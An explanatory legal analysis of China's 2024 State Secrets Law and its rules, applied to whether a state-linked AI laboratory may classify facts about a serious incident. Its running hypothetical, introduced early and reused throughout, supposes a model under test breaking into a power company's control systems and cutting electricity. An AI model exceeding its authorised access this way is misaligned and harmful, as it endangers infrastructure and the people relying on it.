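# China's 2024 State Secrets Law and the classification of information about technology incidents

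## What the 2024 revision changed and why it matters for technology failures

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets sets out what the state may classify, who may do so and for how long, and how officials deal with leaks. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, passed it in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and again on 27 February 2024. The current version took effect on 1 May 2024. The law covers every field of government, and its list of subjects has included science and technology from the start. Neither the law nor the main rules made under it mention artificial intelligence.

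Suppose that a state-linked AI laboratory (one that the Chinese state owns, funds, supervises or contracts) has a serious failure, such as a model under test breaking into a power company's control systems. May the laboratory keep the facts secret, and from whom? A laboratory that is forbidden to tell the public anything can still be required to give the authorities a full account. There is no publicly known case of Chinese officials applying the law to an AI incident, so the answer has to come from the legal texts, practice in other fields and, where neither settles the question, inference.

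### From 1951 to 2024

Provisional regulations of June 1951 governed state secrets until the first law replaced them on 1 May 1989. The Associated Press, in *China Adopts Strict Law for Protection of National Secrets* (1988), described a 35-article law with life sentences and the death penalty for violators. But the law itself sets no sentences and refers serious cases to the criminal law, according to the text that the CECC, a US congressional commission, reproduces in *1989 Law on Guarding State Secrets (Chinese and English Text)*.

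The first version of the law already had today's definition of a state secret, seven categories of subject matter and three levels of secrecy. It set no maximum secrecy periods. Article 14 required each body to set the period for its own secrets, using a method left to the national secrecy office. The law also let state bodies "at various levels" classify whatever secrets arose in them.

The 2010 revision capped secrecy terms and confined the power to classify to central, provincial and city-level organs and the bodies they authorise, with separate rules for the police and state security. It also added a provision, still in force, that information must be made public if laws or administrative regulations require it.

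A draft of the second revision appeared in October 2023. The legislature passed it after two readings, while most Chinese laws get three, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law*. The law grew from 53 articles to 65. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, still presents this version as current in its Japanese translation, *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), last updated in March 2026.

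### Levels and terms

Under Article 2, a state secret is a matter that bears on national security and interests, is determined to be secret through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a limited time. Article 14 sorts secrets into levels by the harm a leak would do, and Article 20 sets the usual maximum term for each level.

| Level | Harm to national security and interests if it leaks | Usual maximum term |
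|---|---|---|
| Top secret (*juemi*) | Extremely serious harm | 30 years |
| Highly secret (*jimi*) | Serious harm | 20 years |
| Secret (*mimi*) | Harm | 10 years |

English translations use different names for the classification levels, so readers should check which level "secret" refers to. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), for example, uses "secret" for the middle level and "confidential" for the lowest.

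The maximum terms in the table have exceptions. Article 20 allows them with the words "unless otherwise provided", and a classification catalogue, the official list of secret matters for one field, can mark an item as secret for the long term. A body can also extend a term before it expires. The detailed rules are in 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification provisions that the national secrecy office issued in March 2025. An extension that would take the total past the catalogue's own maximum needs the consent of the central organ that wrote the catalogue, which has 30 days to decide. If a document carries a level but no term or condition for release, and nobody has given written notice of one, the 30, 20 or 10 years apply by default, so even the lowest level can keep an accident out of public view for a decade. Secrecy ends automatically when the term expires unless the body that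 classified the matter has extended it.

### Who runs the system

The Central Secrecy Commission, a Communist Party body, heads the secrecy system. Its director is Cai Qi, and the law refers to it only as the central leading body for secrecy work. The commission's office also serves as a government agency, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection. That agency and its local counterparts, down to county level, form the secrecy administration, which supervises classification, carries out inspections, rules on doubtful cases and handles leaks. The national agency also draws up the catalogues, alone or with the ministries concerned, except for military catalogues, which are the responsibility of the Central Military Commission.

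The law makes the Party body responsible for strategy, major policy and the coordination of important matters, a narrower role than determining what constitutes a state secret, which is how WilmerHale describes it. The decision about a particular document starts inside an "organ or unit", the law's term for state organs and for other bodies, such as institutes or firms, that are involved with state secrets. The employee who handles the matter proposes a level, and a classification officer (the head of the organ or unit, or someone the head designates) approves it. The head of a laboratory that has an accident could therefore be the first person to decide on secrecy, if the laboratory has the authority to classify.

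### What changed in 2024 and what stayed

A chart by NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, shows the versions side by side, article by article. The main differences follow.

| Subject | 2010 law | 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | No mention | Article 3 puts secrecy work under the Party and its central body |
| Existing secrets | "Regular" review | Yearly review; discipline for officials if a failure to review has serious consequences |
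| Online leaks | Internet companies stop and report leaks, and delete them on request | All network operators must also manage what their users post, and must act on a suspected leak |
| Publishing information | Organs and units follow secrecy rules | Organs and units must carry out a secrecy review first |
| Data | No specific rule | Rules for classified data, and for data that become secret once combined |
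| Departing staff | Limits on new jobs for a set period | Limits on foreign travel in that period too, and a duty of silence that outlasts it |
| Work secrets | No mention | Protection for matters that are not state secrets but whose leak would cause some adverse effect |

The officials who explained these changes talked about leaks. In China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024), the secrecy administration says that digital technology has made managing secrets "increasingly difficult". A longer official question-and-answer text, which the commentator Geotechnopolit translates in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, names artificial intelligence, big data and cloud computing as technologies that demand better protection of secrets, but it does not mention accidents.

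Three of the changes bear directly on technology failures. Article 35 requires a review before a laboratory publishes any statement. Article 64, the work secrets clause, provides a ground for withholding facts that do not qualify as state secrets. The duty on network operators also affects people outside the laboratory. If an engineer or a customer posts an account of the accident and the platform suspects a leak of state secrets, the platform must stop the post from spreading, keep the records and report it.

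The 2024 revision kept the core of the law, repeating word for word the 2010 definition in Article 2 and the list of seven categories, now in Article 13. On the face of the text, a fact about an accident that could not have been a state secret in 2023 cannot be one today. But catalogues turn the broad categories into concrete items, and the secrecy administration and the ministries can amend these catalogues without going back to the legislature. The law requires their publication only "within the relevant scope", so an outsider may have no way of knowing that a catalogue has changed.

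### A wider law or a tidier one

Commentators disagreed about how much the changes matter, and some saw them as widening secrecy. Zhang reports in *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision* that when the draft came out, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China asked for clarity on terms, and He Zhiwei, a Beijing criminal lawyer, feared that "a random government entity" could label something a state secret. WilmerHale worries most about work secrets, which it considers open to arbitrary or expansive interpretation, and about new powers to delegate classification. It expects self-censorship as a result.

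Others saw the revision mostly as codification. An official of the legislature's legal commission said that the law wrote existing measures and experience into statute, according to Xinhua's *China adopts revised Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The Chinese firm Global Law Office calls the revisions "relatively insubstantial". Geotechnopolit argues in more detail that civil servants have had a legal duty to keep work secrets since 2005, and that the investigative powers that alarmed foreign readers were already in 2014 regulations. Geotechnopolit also translates a committee report showing that members of the Standing Committee and local representatives wanted to prevent overbroad classification. The final text accordingly requires catalogues to be "necessary and reasonable".

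For state secrets proper, the reading that the revision codified existing practice fits the text better. Even the power to delegate classification is not entirely new, because senior organs could already authorise others to classify under the 2010 law. The revision adds a second route, through the secrecy administration, for special circumstances. The 2025 provisions give examples of these circumstances, such as a body with no clear supervising ministry or a request that spans several fields. An AI laboratory could well be in either situation.

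Concerns about work secrets have some basis. Geotechnopolit argues that the concept is aimed at government staff, and the 2005 duty did bind only civil servants. But Article 64 binds organs and units, including research institutes and companies that handle state secrets, whether or not their engineers are civil servants. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* argues that the concept is old but that its place in the law makes it stronger, which seems about right.

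### Which text outranks which

Chinese legal texts rank by who issued them, and a lower text may add detail to a higher one but may not contradict it. The law comes first. Below it are the implementing regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree issuing them, and their 74 articles took effect on 1 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). The classification provisions rank lower because a single agency issued them. They took effect on 1 May 2025 and replaced two sets of rules from 2014 and 2017. Near the bottom are provincial rules, such as Henan's measures, 河南省人民政府's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since 1 February 2026.

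The duty to report leaks shows how the State Council's implementing regulations add detail to the law. Article 47 of the law says that an organ or unit that learns of a leak must deal with it at once and report it "promptly" to the secrecy administration. Article 61 of the regulations, which the Fujian Department of Water Resources reprints in full, sets a 24-hour deadline and requires the body to report to its own superior department as well. Someone who relied on the law alone would not know about the deadline. The law and the regulations also outrank provincial and agency rules, so a laboratory that cites one of those rules as its reason for silence has a weak case if the law or the regulations require disclosure.

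### Telling the authorities and telling the public

Here, an incident report is a notice to a government authority that something has gone wrong. Public disclosure means making information available to the public, users, the press or foreign bodies. Chinese secrecy law treats the two very differently, although people use "reported" for both in everyday speech.

A regulator can lawfully receive a fact that the laboratory has properly classified. Article 21 of the law restricts knowledge of a state secret to the smallest group that the work requires, but lets someone outside that group learn it for work purposes with approval. Under the 2025 provisions, another body that needs the fact must get consent from the body that classified it. The public must wait until the classification term expires or the responsible body declassifies the fact. Even then, Article 42 of the implementing regulations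 requires a secrecy review of each item before release.

By contrast, the rules require sensitive information to reach the authorities quickly. When a state secret leaks, the organ or unit has 24 hours to report it, and the local secrecy administration then has 24 hours to pass the report to the national one. But Article 61 covers only leaks. If the model in the example above disrupts the power company without exposing a secret, the article requires no report, and any duty to report has to come from another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

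The secrecy law does not cancel any duty to report under another law. Classification does change how a report may be sent, because the law bars sending documents that contain state secrets by ordinary post or courier, and sending the secrets themselves over the internet without approved protection. The laboratory's message to its supervising ministry therefore still counts as an incident report even if all of it is top secret, but it has to go by a secure route. Sending the same message to a foreign university that helped to build the model is a disclosure, and Article 37 requires a separate official procedure for giving state secrets to a foreign body.

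## Establish whether the laboratory and its staff are bound

Article 5 of the law, which NPC Observer reproduces in Chinese, requires state organs, the armed forces, political parties, companies, public institutions, social organisations and individual citizens to keep state secrets. Nobody may unlawfully copy, record or store a state secret, or bring one into private dealings or correspondence. Anyone who notices a leak must try to contain it and tell the body concerned. If the model in the earlier example broke into the power company and the laboratory's engineers saw classified details of the grid, they would have to keep those details secret, whoever employed them.

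Article 7 requires only organs and units to run a classification system. Each must set up a secrecy office or name someone to do the job. The State Council's implementing regulations make the head of the body responsible overall, and require the body to decide which posts are classified, vet the people who fill them and report on its secrecy work every year. A laboratory that is not an organ or unit has none of these duties and no power to mark its own accident report as secret.

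### Involvement, not ownership

The test in Article 7 is involvement with state secrets, with no ownership threshold, list of names or minimum quantity. Morrison Foerster similarly reads the law as mainly affecting government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. For a laboratory that is not itself a state organ, the question is therefore whether it produces, receives or holds state secrets, and the answer can change on the day it signs a contract.

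The safer reading is that a contractor holding state secrets is a unit, though this is an inference from the wording and not a ruling. Article 7 makes no exception for contractors. Under Article 71 of the implementing regulations, a contractor can lose its secrecy qualification for failing to report a leak within the prescribed time, and the only such deadline in the regulations is the 24-hour one for organs and units. Some doubt remains because Articles 41 and 42 of the law describe organs and units hiring "enterprises and public institutions" for classified work, as if the contractor were a different kind of body, and the regulations have separate penalty articles for the two. This could mean that a contractor never becomes an organ or unit.

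It is also unclear how much of a company the status covers. Article 7 applies to the whole organization, not just one project. Read literally, it would require a developer with a single classified contract to carry out a secrecy review of everything it publishes, including a notice about a fault in its consumer chatbot. It is unknown whether officials enforce the rule that broadly.

### Five kinds of laboratory

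Founders and supervisors don't settle a laboratory's status, but they show where to look for evidence and who would receive its questions about secrecy.

| Laboratory | Founder or owner | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | The Academy, a public institution directly under the State Council | The Academy |
| University laboratory | The university, usually with no separate legal personality for the laboratory | The university, which answers to the Ministry of Education, another ministry or a province |
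| Government-founded AI institute | Usually a city government, sometimes with a ministry | Varies; its registration should name a sponsor or supervising body |
| State-owned firm | Central or local government | Usually a state assets commission |
| Private developer with state contracts | Private shareholders | No parent department; the contracting body oversees the classified work |

An organ or unit must have internal secrecy rules, but neither the law nor the regulations require it to publish them. A secrecy committee shown on a laboratory's website is good evidence that the laboratory handles secrets, but the absence of one from the website is hardly evidence either way.

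**An Academy institute** may well meet the definition. The Academy has done weapons and space research since the 1950s, and many of its institutes have held secrets for decades. An institute that works only on open models of crop disease, for instance, could still fall outside the definition. An institute may also follow a partner's rules. The Academy's Institute of Soil and Water Conservation, for example, is affiliated with Northwest A&F University and posts the university's secrecy rules on its website.

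**A university laboratory** takes its status from the university. Northwest A&F University's provisional measures on secrecy work (*西北农林科技大学保密工作暂行办法*) assign the work to a secrecy committee under the university's Party committee. They also require every department to have a secrecy group and one to three part-time secrecy officers. The department where a possible secret arises proposes a level and a term, and the committee reviews the proposal before asking a higher secrecy department to decide. A laboratory director at this university could therefore start the process after an accident but could not make the final decision. The measures are undated and follow the wording of the 2010 law, so the university may have replaced them since.

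**A government-founded AI institute** is the hardest kind of laboratory to assess. The Beijing Academy of AI opened in 2018 with backing from the city government and the science ministry, and Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020 with support from Shanghai's government. Public money and an official founder do not satisfy Article 7 unless the institute has some involvement with secrets. Both institutes publish papers and release models openly, which suggests that much of their work is unclassified, but an institute that does this can still have a classified project. An outsider would need evidence of such a project, such as a procurement notice or a job advertisement for a classified post.

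**A state-owned firm** can be anything from a defence electronics group, which certainly holds secrets, to a supermarket chain. Neither state ownership nor tight control over managers makes the firm's AI laboratory a unit under the secrecy law. State firms are known to hold their senior executives' passports, as Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (2026) notes, but they do so because of the executives' rank. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers writing for the firm Han Kun, write that managers of state firms generally count as public officials, who face their own rules on private travel.

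A private developer starts outside the state secrets system and enters it by taking on classified work. Selling a chatbot to a city's complaints hotline would not bring it in, as long as the work exposed it to nothing secret.

### How a private firm is drawn in

Some kinds of work require a secrecy qualification, a licence that the secrecy administration grants after a review, alone or with other departments. Article 41 of the law lists them:

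- making, copying, repairing or destroying the documents and devices that carry state secrets;
- integrating classified information systems;
- weapons research and production;
- building classified military facilities.

The list ends with a general reference to other such business, so it may not be complete. A company that trains a target-recognition model for a missile would need the qualification. A company that installs a language model on a ministry's classified network probably would too, since that looks like systems integration.

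Article 47 of the implementing regulations sets conditions for any company or institution that does classified work, whether or not the work needs a licence. The organisation must be a legal person established in China for at least a year, with no criminal record and no leak case in the past year. Staff who do the classified work must be Chinese nationals, unless the state provides otherwise. The organisation also needs secrecy rules, people to run them, and premises and equipment that meet the secrecy standards. The nationality rule could be the most awkward for an AI developer, because a foreign researcher who knows the model best might be unable to help investigate its failure.

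A licensed company must send the secrecy administration a self-inspection report each year. It may not lend out its certificate, do types of work the certificate doesn't cover, or pass classified work to another company. A licence for systems integration therefore does not entitle an AI developer to take on weapons research.

A company can handle state secrets without a licence, so a developer that lacks one may still hold secrets. Under Article 49, an organ or unit that commissions classified work of a type not on the list must check the company's professional ability and its capacity to manage secrets. Fine-tuning a model on a ministry's classified documents might be work of this type.

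With or without a licence, the commissioning body has to sign a secrecy agreement with the companies and individuals involved, set the level of secrecy, state its requirements and supervise the work throughout. After an accident, this agreement is the first document to ask for because it should identify the secret part of the project and the official body to consult. The agreement cannot turn an ordinary fact into a state secret, because Article 2 requires a legal procedure for that. A clause that forbids the developer to discuss "any matter relating to the project" may well be enforceable as a contract, but it does not prove that the cause of the accident is classified.

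An authorised organ can also delegate classification authority to a company in writing, but the company cannot delegate it further. Few of the duties described here depend on having this authority. A developer without it must still protect the secrets it receives and carry over their existing classification if its accident report repeats them.

### Staff in classified posts

The law has stricter rules for people in classified posts, whom it calls classified staff (*shemi renyuan*). Article 43 divides them into core, important and ordinary grades, according to how deeply their work involves secrets. The law does not say how much involvement puts someone in each grade.

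Whether someone counts as classified staff depends on their post, and working for an organ or unit isn't enough. At Northwest A&F University, the category covers senior administrators who regularly handle secrets, people in key secrecy departments, secrecy officers, and those who learn state secrets through a classified engineering, research or production task. A machine-learning researcher would usually fall into the last group. A colleague on an unclassified project would have only the general duty in Article 5.

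Before someone takes up a classified post, the personnel department must vet them, and it can ask the police or state security for help. The university's vetting form asks for the nationality, address and employer of family members. The person must also receive secrecy training and sign an undertaking. The implementing regulations require regular repeat vetting.

Article 45 requires approval for foreign travel. The employer's personnel and secrecy offices give an opinion, and the decision goes to whoever has the power to approve the employee's travel under the rules on personnel and foreign affairs. The authorities must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. Travellers must have secrecy training before they leave and must report on their time abroad.

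An employee who leaves the post enters a restricted period (*tuomiqi*). Before it begins, the employee attends an interview, signs another undertaking and returns classified documents and equipment, and the employer cuts off access to classified systems. During the period, the former employee may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules. The employer sets the length of the period, and neither the law nor the regulations specify one. At Northwest A&F, the department head must propose a specific period for anyone who resigns or transfers out, and a university leader must approve it.

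Even after that period, an engineer who has left a classified AI project must keep quiet about its accidents for as long as the facts remain state secrets. Article 43 provides for compensation, under state rules, for staff whose lawful interests are harmed by secrecy.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

Since early 2025, news organisations have reported that leading Chinese AI researchers cannot travel freely. The reports don't establish that the secrecy law is the reason. If it were, the restrictions would suggest that private developers such as DeepSeek already have staff in classified posts.

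The earliest limits were warnings, not a formal ban. GZERO Media (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had told AI leaders to avoid the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal China's technical progress, or that the US might detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

Later that March, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025) that executives at DeepSeek, the Zhejiang-linked developer whose models had just become famous, had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. They cited three people familiar with the company. According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, DeepSeek's parent company High-Flyer was holding some employees' passports. Firstpost also quotes a journalist who said the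 purpose was to protect information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets".

That phrase is the closest the DeepSeek coverage comes to the secrecy law, but it is only loosely related, since it describes information that *might* be secret and lists commercial secrets first. The Decoder adds that nobody had confirmed whether DeepSeek's management or the government imposed the limits. Even if executives gave the order, officials may have asked them to.

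By May 2026, Bloomberg had reported, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies required some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Some of them had previously only needed to report their plans. The aim was to guard against technology leaks. Bloomberg's article names no law as the basis for the requirement, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the restrictions "informal" and describes researchers handing their passports to their employers.

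In September, according to a further Bloomberg report relayed by Taiwan's Newtalk in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to leave China, even for short trips. Officials regarded these executives' work as important to national security. The report did not describe a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family. The headline of 星島日報's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) calls the people affected *shemi renyuan*, the secrecy law's term for classified staff, but the newspaper's summary describes them as startup founders and heads of core companies and gives no legal basis for the label.

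Article 45 requires classified staff to get prior approval for foreign travel, so the secrecy law could be an unstated basis for some of these limits. Two details suggest it isn't the whole explanation. First, Bloomberg's sources said the authorities chose people for their importance to the country, whereas Article 45 covers people in posts that an employer has designated as classified. Second, neither the law nor its implementing regulations require the spouses or children of classified staff to ask permission.

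A newer regulation, State Council Order No. 841, provides a different ground for keeping people in China. It took effect on 15 September 2026 and is available in English as Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The ban requires a violation, and the article doesn't mention state secrets. Song and Guan conclude that nobody may face an exit ban under this power merely because of their occupation or employer. They also distinguish a formal ban, which border officers enforce, from an employer's approval procedures and custody of passports.

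Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, was more wary in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), saying that outsiders would learn how China used its "wide remit" only from actual cases. There may be few so far, as TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about trade controls, found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology provision by 6 November. The order cannot explain the limits reported in 2025 and May 2026, because they came before it.

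A person under an exit ban might not know its basis either. Order No. 841 normally requires written notice of the facts, reasons and legal grounds, but the authorities can withhold it if it might affect national security. An AI researcher's missing passport is therefore weak evidence that the laboratory handles state secrets. A signed secrecy undertaking, or a restricted period after leaving the job, imposed under the secrecy rules, would be much stronger evidence.

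## Test whether the incident information is a state secret

An accident at a laboratory that holds state secrets may involve none of them. Secrecy applies to particular information, so anyone judging an incident file has to assess each piece of information in it separately. They first determine whether its subject and possible harm fit Article 13 of the law, then whether a classification catalogue lists the matter, and then which classification level applies. Information that meets these tests becomes a state secret only when someone with the power to classify it does so.

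### Subject and harm

Article 13, which NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* sets beside its 2010 and draft versions, covers secret matters in seven categories:

- major decisions on state affairs;
- national defence and the armed forces;
- diplomacy and foreign affairs, including secrets that China has an obligation to foreign parties to keep;
- economic and social development;
- science and technology;
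- the protection of national security and the investigation of crimes;
- other matters that the national secrecy administration determines to be secret.

An AI accident falls under science and technology almost automatically, and other categories may apply too. If the model that broke into the power company also cut off electricity, the facts could concern economic and social development. If the armed forces had commissioned the model, the facts could concern defence. Only the national secrecy administration can add to the final, catch-all category, so a laboratory or provincial office cannot rely on it without a decision from that agency.

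The categories rule out very little and are partly circular, since they refer to "secret matters" in each field without explaining what makes a matter secret. The harm requirement matters more. Article 13 sets a low bar, requiring only that a leak "may" damage China's security or interests in politics, the economy, defence, diplomacy or another field. The secrecy levels in Article 14, however, depend on what a leak *would* do. Someone arguing against secrecy could therefore claim that a remote risk satisfies Article 13 but doesn't justify any secrecy level, though this argument rests only on the wording.

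The relevant harm is the harm a leak would cause, which can be quite different from the harm the accident caused. Suppose the break-in left half a city without electricity for a night. Everyone in the city already knows about the outage, so leaking that fact would add little harm. But if other power companies still have the flaw that let the model in, someone who read about it in a leaked report could exploit it.

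A matter that meets the test must be classified. Under the 2025 classification provisions, an employee who fails to classify such a matter can be disciplined if the consequences are serious. This gives employees a reason to propose secrecy in doubtful cases after an accident.

### Finding the catalogue entry

A catalogue has a main text, which describes the field's secrets in general terms, and a table, which lists each secret matter with its secrecy level, its term, its permitted readers and the tier of government at which it arises. The tier is easy to overlook, but if the table places a matter at the ministry tier and a city institute produces something similar, the institute must ask its superior body to decide.

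Outsiders can see only part of the 2020 surveying and mapping catalogue, for example. The foreign ministry's website has the official notice with the main text, which sets out types of harm for each level of secrecy. At the lowest level, these include damage to the core technology of surveying and to "social stability and ethnic unity". The catalogue's table should show which maps, coordinates or datasets these phrases cover. In the copy from Yinchuan's natural resources bureau, the table has columns for level, term and readers, but the first entry is just the word "omitted".

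That gap may be lawful, because the law does not require full publication and the classification provisions require officials to classify any catalogue content that is itself a state secret. An outsider can therefore complete the Article 13 test and still be unable to find out whether the matter is on a list. If there is a catalogue for AI, its table could be just as hard to see.

The relevant catalogue may be one for a field other than AI. The provisions direct bodies with classification authority to consult the catalogues of related fields as well as their own. The surveying catalogue likewise refers users to other ministries' rules for secrets that concern those ministries. Investigators of the power company break-in would have to check whatever catalogue covers electricity. If a mapping model had published the coordinates of a military site, investigators would start with the surveying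 and military catalogues.

The 2024 law also made it easier to create a catalogue for a subject that no single ministry controls. NPC Observer's comparison shows that the 2010 text required the national secrecy administration to write each civilian catalogue with another central body. The administration can now write one alone, which looks useful for a subject like AI.

People inside the laboratory can find out much more. A body with classification authority must use the catalogues to draw up a list of its own secrets. The list must show the content of each item, the department or post that produces it, and the catalogue it is based on. The head of the body approves the list and files it with the secrecy administration at the same level of government. An inspector or a lawyer with access should ask for this list first. Neither the provisions nor the State Council's implementing regulations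 give an outsider a right to see it.

### What the science and technology rules cover

For research, the fullest public guide is *科学技术保密规定* (2015), the science and technology secrecy provisions that the science ministry and the national secrecy office issued in November 2015. They apply to plans, programmes, projects and results. A matter in one of these must be classified if it bears on national security and interests and a leak could:

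- weaken China's defence or public security capabilities;
- make its science and technology less competitive internationally;
- hold back long-term economic and social development;
- damage the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations.

The ground about competitiveness could cover a great deal of AI work. A training method that foreign rivals lack would qualify even if it had no military use. But this ground protects what makes a model good, and an account of a failure may not reveal that. The ground about reputation is more troubling, because an accident can embarrass a country. It refers to the state's reputation, however, so a laboratory cannot properly rely on it just to protect its own.

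The provisions also require the classifier to identify the "key points" of each secret, meaning the core content that must stay protected. These can include:

- development strategies, policies and special plans that are unsuitable for publication;
- the goals, technical route and process of a classified project;
- data, materials and other information from sensitive fields;
- essential know-how, parameters and processes;
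- the secret uses of a result.

A final item covers other core information whose leak would harm national security or interests. The list mentions neither accidents nor failed experiments. Information about a failure could still count as "process", since a record of what went wrong in a classified project is part of how the project was done. Chinese practice treats such records as ordinary scientific output. *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, a marking standard on the science ministry's website, defines a scientific report as one that may contain positive and negative results. It grades reports by their technical content, from open through restricted to the three levels of state secret. The restricted grade is for know-how or sensitive information, so a laboratory can limit who reads a report on a failure without classifying it as a state secret.

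Under the 2015 provisions, bodies must deal with classification at five stages of research management: planning, setting up programmes, approving projects, evaluating results and accepting finished work. Most accidents would happen between approval and acceptance, so a classified project should already have its key points when something goes wrong. These provide a baseline set before anyone had a motive to hide the accident. If the approved key points cover only a sensor design, the laboratory needs some other basis for classifying a mistake in its access controls.

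No revision of the 2015 provisions is known, but one may exist. They replaced rules from 1995, so going this long without a revision would not be unusual. The specific catalogue for science and technology is a separate document, which the authorities can change without amending the provisions. Defence science also has its own rules, so a military AI project may fall largely outside the 2015 provisions.

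### Level and term

If a catalogue lists the matter, the classification provisions forbid assigning it a higher or lower level than the one listed there. A laboratory cannot mark a listed "secret" item top secret because the accident was embarrassing, or leave it unmarked because a leak seems unlikely.

For an unlisted matter, the person proposing the level has to apply the harm test in Article 14 directly. Under the science and technology provisions, scientific matters are in principle not top secret unless a leak would do especially serious damage, so a civilian research accident would more plausibly be classified at one of the two lower levels.

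The classifier has more discretion over the term. It must be a reasonable period within the catalogue's maximum, normally in days, months or years. If nobody can fix a period, the classifier can set a date for release or a condition, which must be clear, specific and reasonable. For the break-in report, "until every power company has fixed the flaw" might be a sensible condition, but "until the matter is no longer sensitive" would not be specific enough. A laboratory may choose an indefinite term only if the catalogue expressly provides for one.

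### Who may classify

Whether incident information is a state secret depends on how the information came about and whether a catalogue lists it. The table combines the routes in the implementing regulations and the classification provisions.

| What the laboratory has | Who classifies it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A listed matter within its authority | Its classification officer | When the secret arises |
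| A listed matter beyond its authority | A superior body with authority or, if there is no superior, the department in charge of the field or the secrecy administration | "Immediate" referral, with no deadline for the decision |
| Content from an existing secret | Its classification officer, with no authority of its own needed | None stated |
| An unlisted matter | The national or provincial secrecy administration | 10 working days to refer and 10 to decide |
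| Unlisted data that become sensitive once combined | The central body in charge of the field | None stated |

Original classification means classifying a newly produced matter because a catalogue lists it, and it requires classification authority. Central and provincial organs can set all three levels, and city-level organs can set the lower two. County governments, research institutes and companies have no authority of their own, so most laboratories need an authorized organ to delegate it to them.

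An authorising organ can delegate classification authority to a body that "often" produces secrets in the organ's field. The provisions define "often" as an average of at least six original secrets a year over the past three years, which a new AI institute would struggle to meet. If the institute does classified work for the organ, the organ can instead delegate authority over specific matters. The organ cannot delegate authority to classify at a higher level than it can itself, so a city government could not let its institute mark anything top secret.

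The organ has 30 days to decide on an application. Its written decision must state the levels, subjects and period covered, and the period is usually no more than five years. After an accident, these details help establish whether the laboratory had the authority to classify information about it. The laboratory can't use a delegation for a missile guidance project to classify a fault in its medical chatbot, and it can't use a delegation that expired a month before the accident at all. The organ should also withdraw the authority if the laboratory stops producing such secrets often.

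A laboratory without sufficient authority to classify a listed secret must still protect the information at once and refer it upwards. An Academy of Sciences institute would naturally ask the Academy first. A private developer has no superior body, so it would go to the department in charge of the field or to the secrecy administration. Under the 2015 science rules, bodies with no department in charge can turn to the provincial science department as a last resort. Requests about technologies and products that need official approval to enter the market go to the State Council department that gives the approval, which could matter for an AI system sold as a medical device.

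### The decision on paper

The implementing regulations require information to be classified at the same time as the secret arises. The employee who handles the matter must propose a level, a term and a group of permitted readers for the classification officer to approve. Under measures from Henan's provincial government (河南省人民政府), the employee marks and protects the document before the officer signs off. A secrecy mark on a draft from the night of an accident may therefore be only a proposal.

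The written record must name the employee, the officer and the basis for the decision. An officer designated by the laboratory's head cannot appoint a substitute. Every organ or unit must publish the names and powers of its officers internally, so if the communications director signed the accident report, staff can check whether that person had the power to sign.

A complete mark gives the classification level, a star, and then the secrecy term or the date or condition for release. The record should also limit readers to named individuals or, if that is impossible, to particular bodies, departments or posts. If the item cannot be marked, perhaps because it is information on a running system, the body that classified it must notify the permitted readers in writing.

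The timing of a classification can suggest whether it was justified. Engineers may learn the cause of an accident weeks after the event, and a new secret could arise then. If a laboratory knew a fact for six weeks and classified it only on the day a journalist called, the delay is harder to explain. However, the regulations don't say that late classification is void, and a late decision by an authorised officer might well stand.

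Information without a secrecy mark may still be a state secret. In a suspected leak case, investigators can ask the national or provincial secrecy administration to determine whether the information is a state secret and at what level. The agency applies the law and the catalogues, and has 30 days to answer, with a possible extension of another 30. Time spent consulting experts does not count toward the deadline. An engineer who posts an unmarked incident log might not learn whether it is a state secret until after the investigation has begun.

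Accidents often involve several organisations. When two or more bodies produce a secret together, the lead body decides its classification after consulting the others. For a temporary investigation team, the body that handles the team's daily work decides. If a ministry sets up the inquiry into the power company break-in and runs its office, the ministry rather than the laboratory would classify the inquiry's own findings.

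### Carrying over an existing classification

Derivative classification applies when new material carries over the content of an existing secret. It requires no classification authority because somebody else made the original decision. A private developer with a single ministry contract can lawfully mark its accident report secret in this way.

Article 18 of the law, as NPC Observer's chart shows, now deals with this separately and covers both secrets that come down from a superior and secrets that belong to another body. The implementing regulations allow it in four situations:

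- the new matter is identical to the existing secret;
- it involves the marked secret parts of that secret;
- it summarises, edits together or gives further detail of the secret;
- the body that made the original classification has set explicit requirements for using it.

A document that reproduces classified material takes its level, term and permitted readers from the original. If the ministry gave the developer a classified plan of its network, and the accident report reproduces part of the plan to show how the model got in, that part is classified at the plan's level. The developer cannot raise the level, even if the accident made the plan seem more sensitive.

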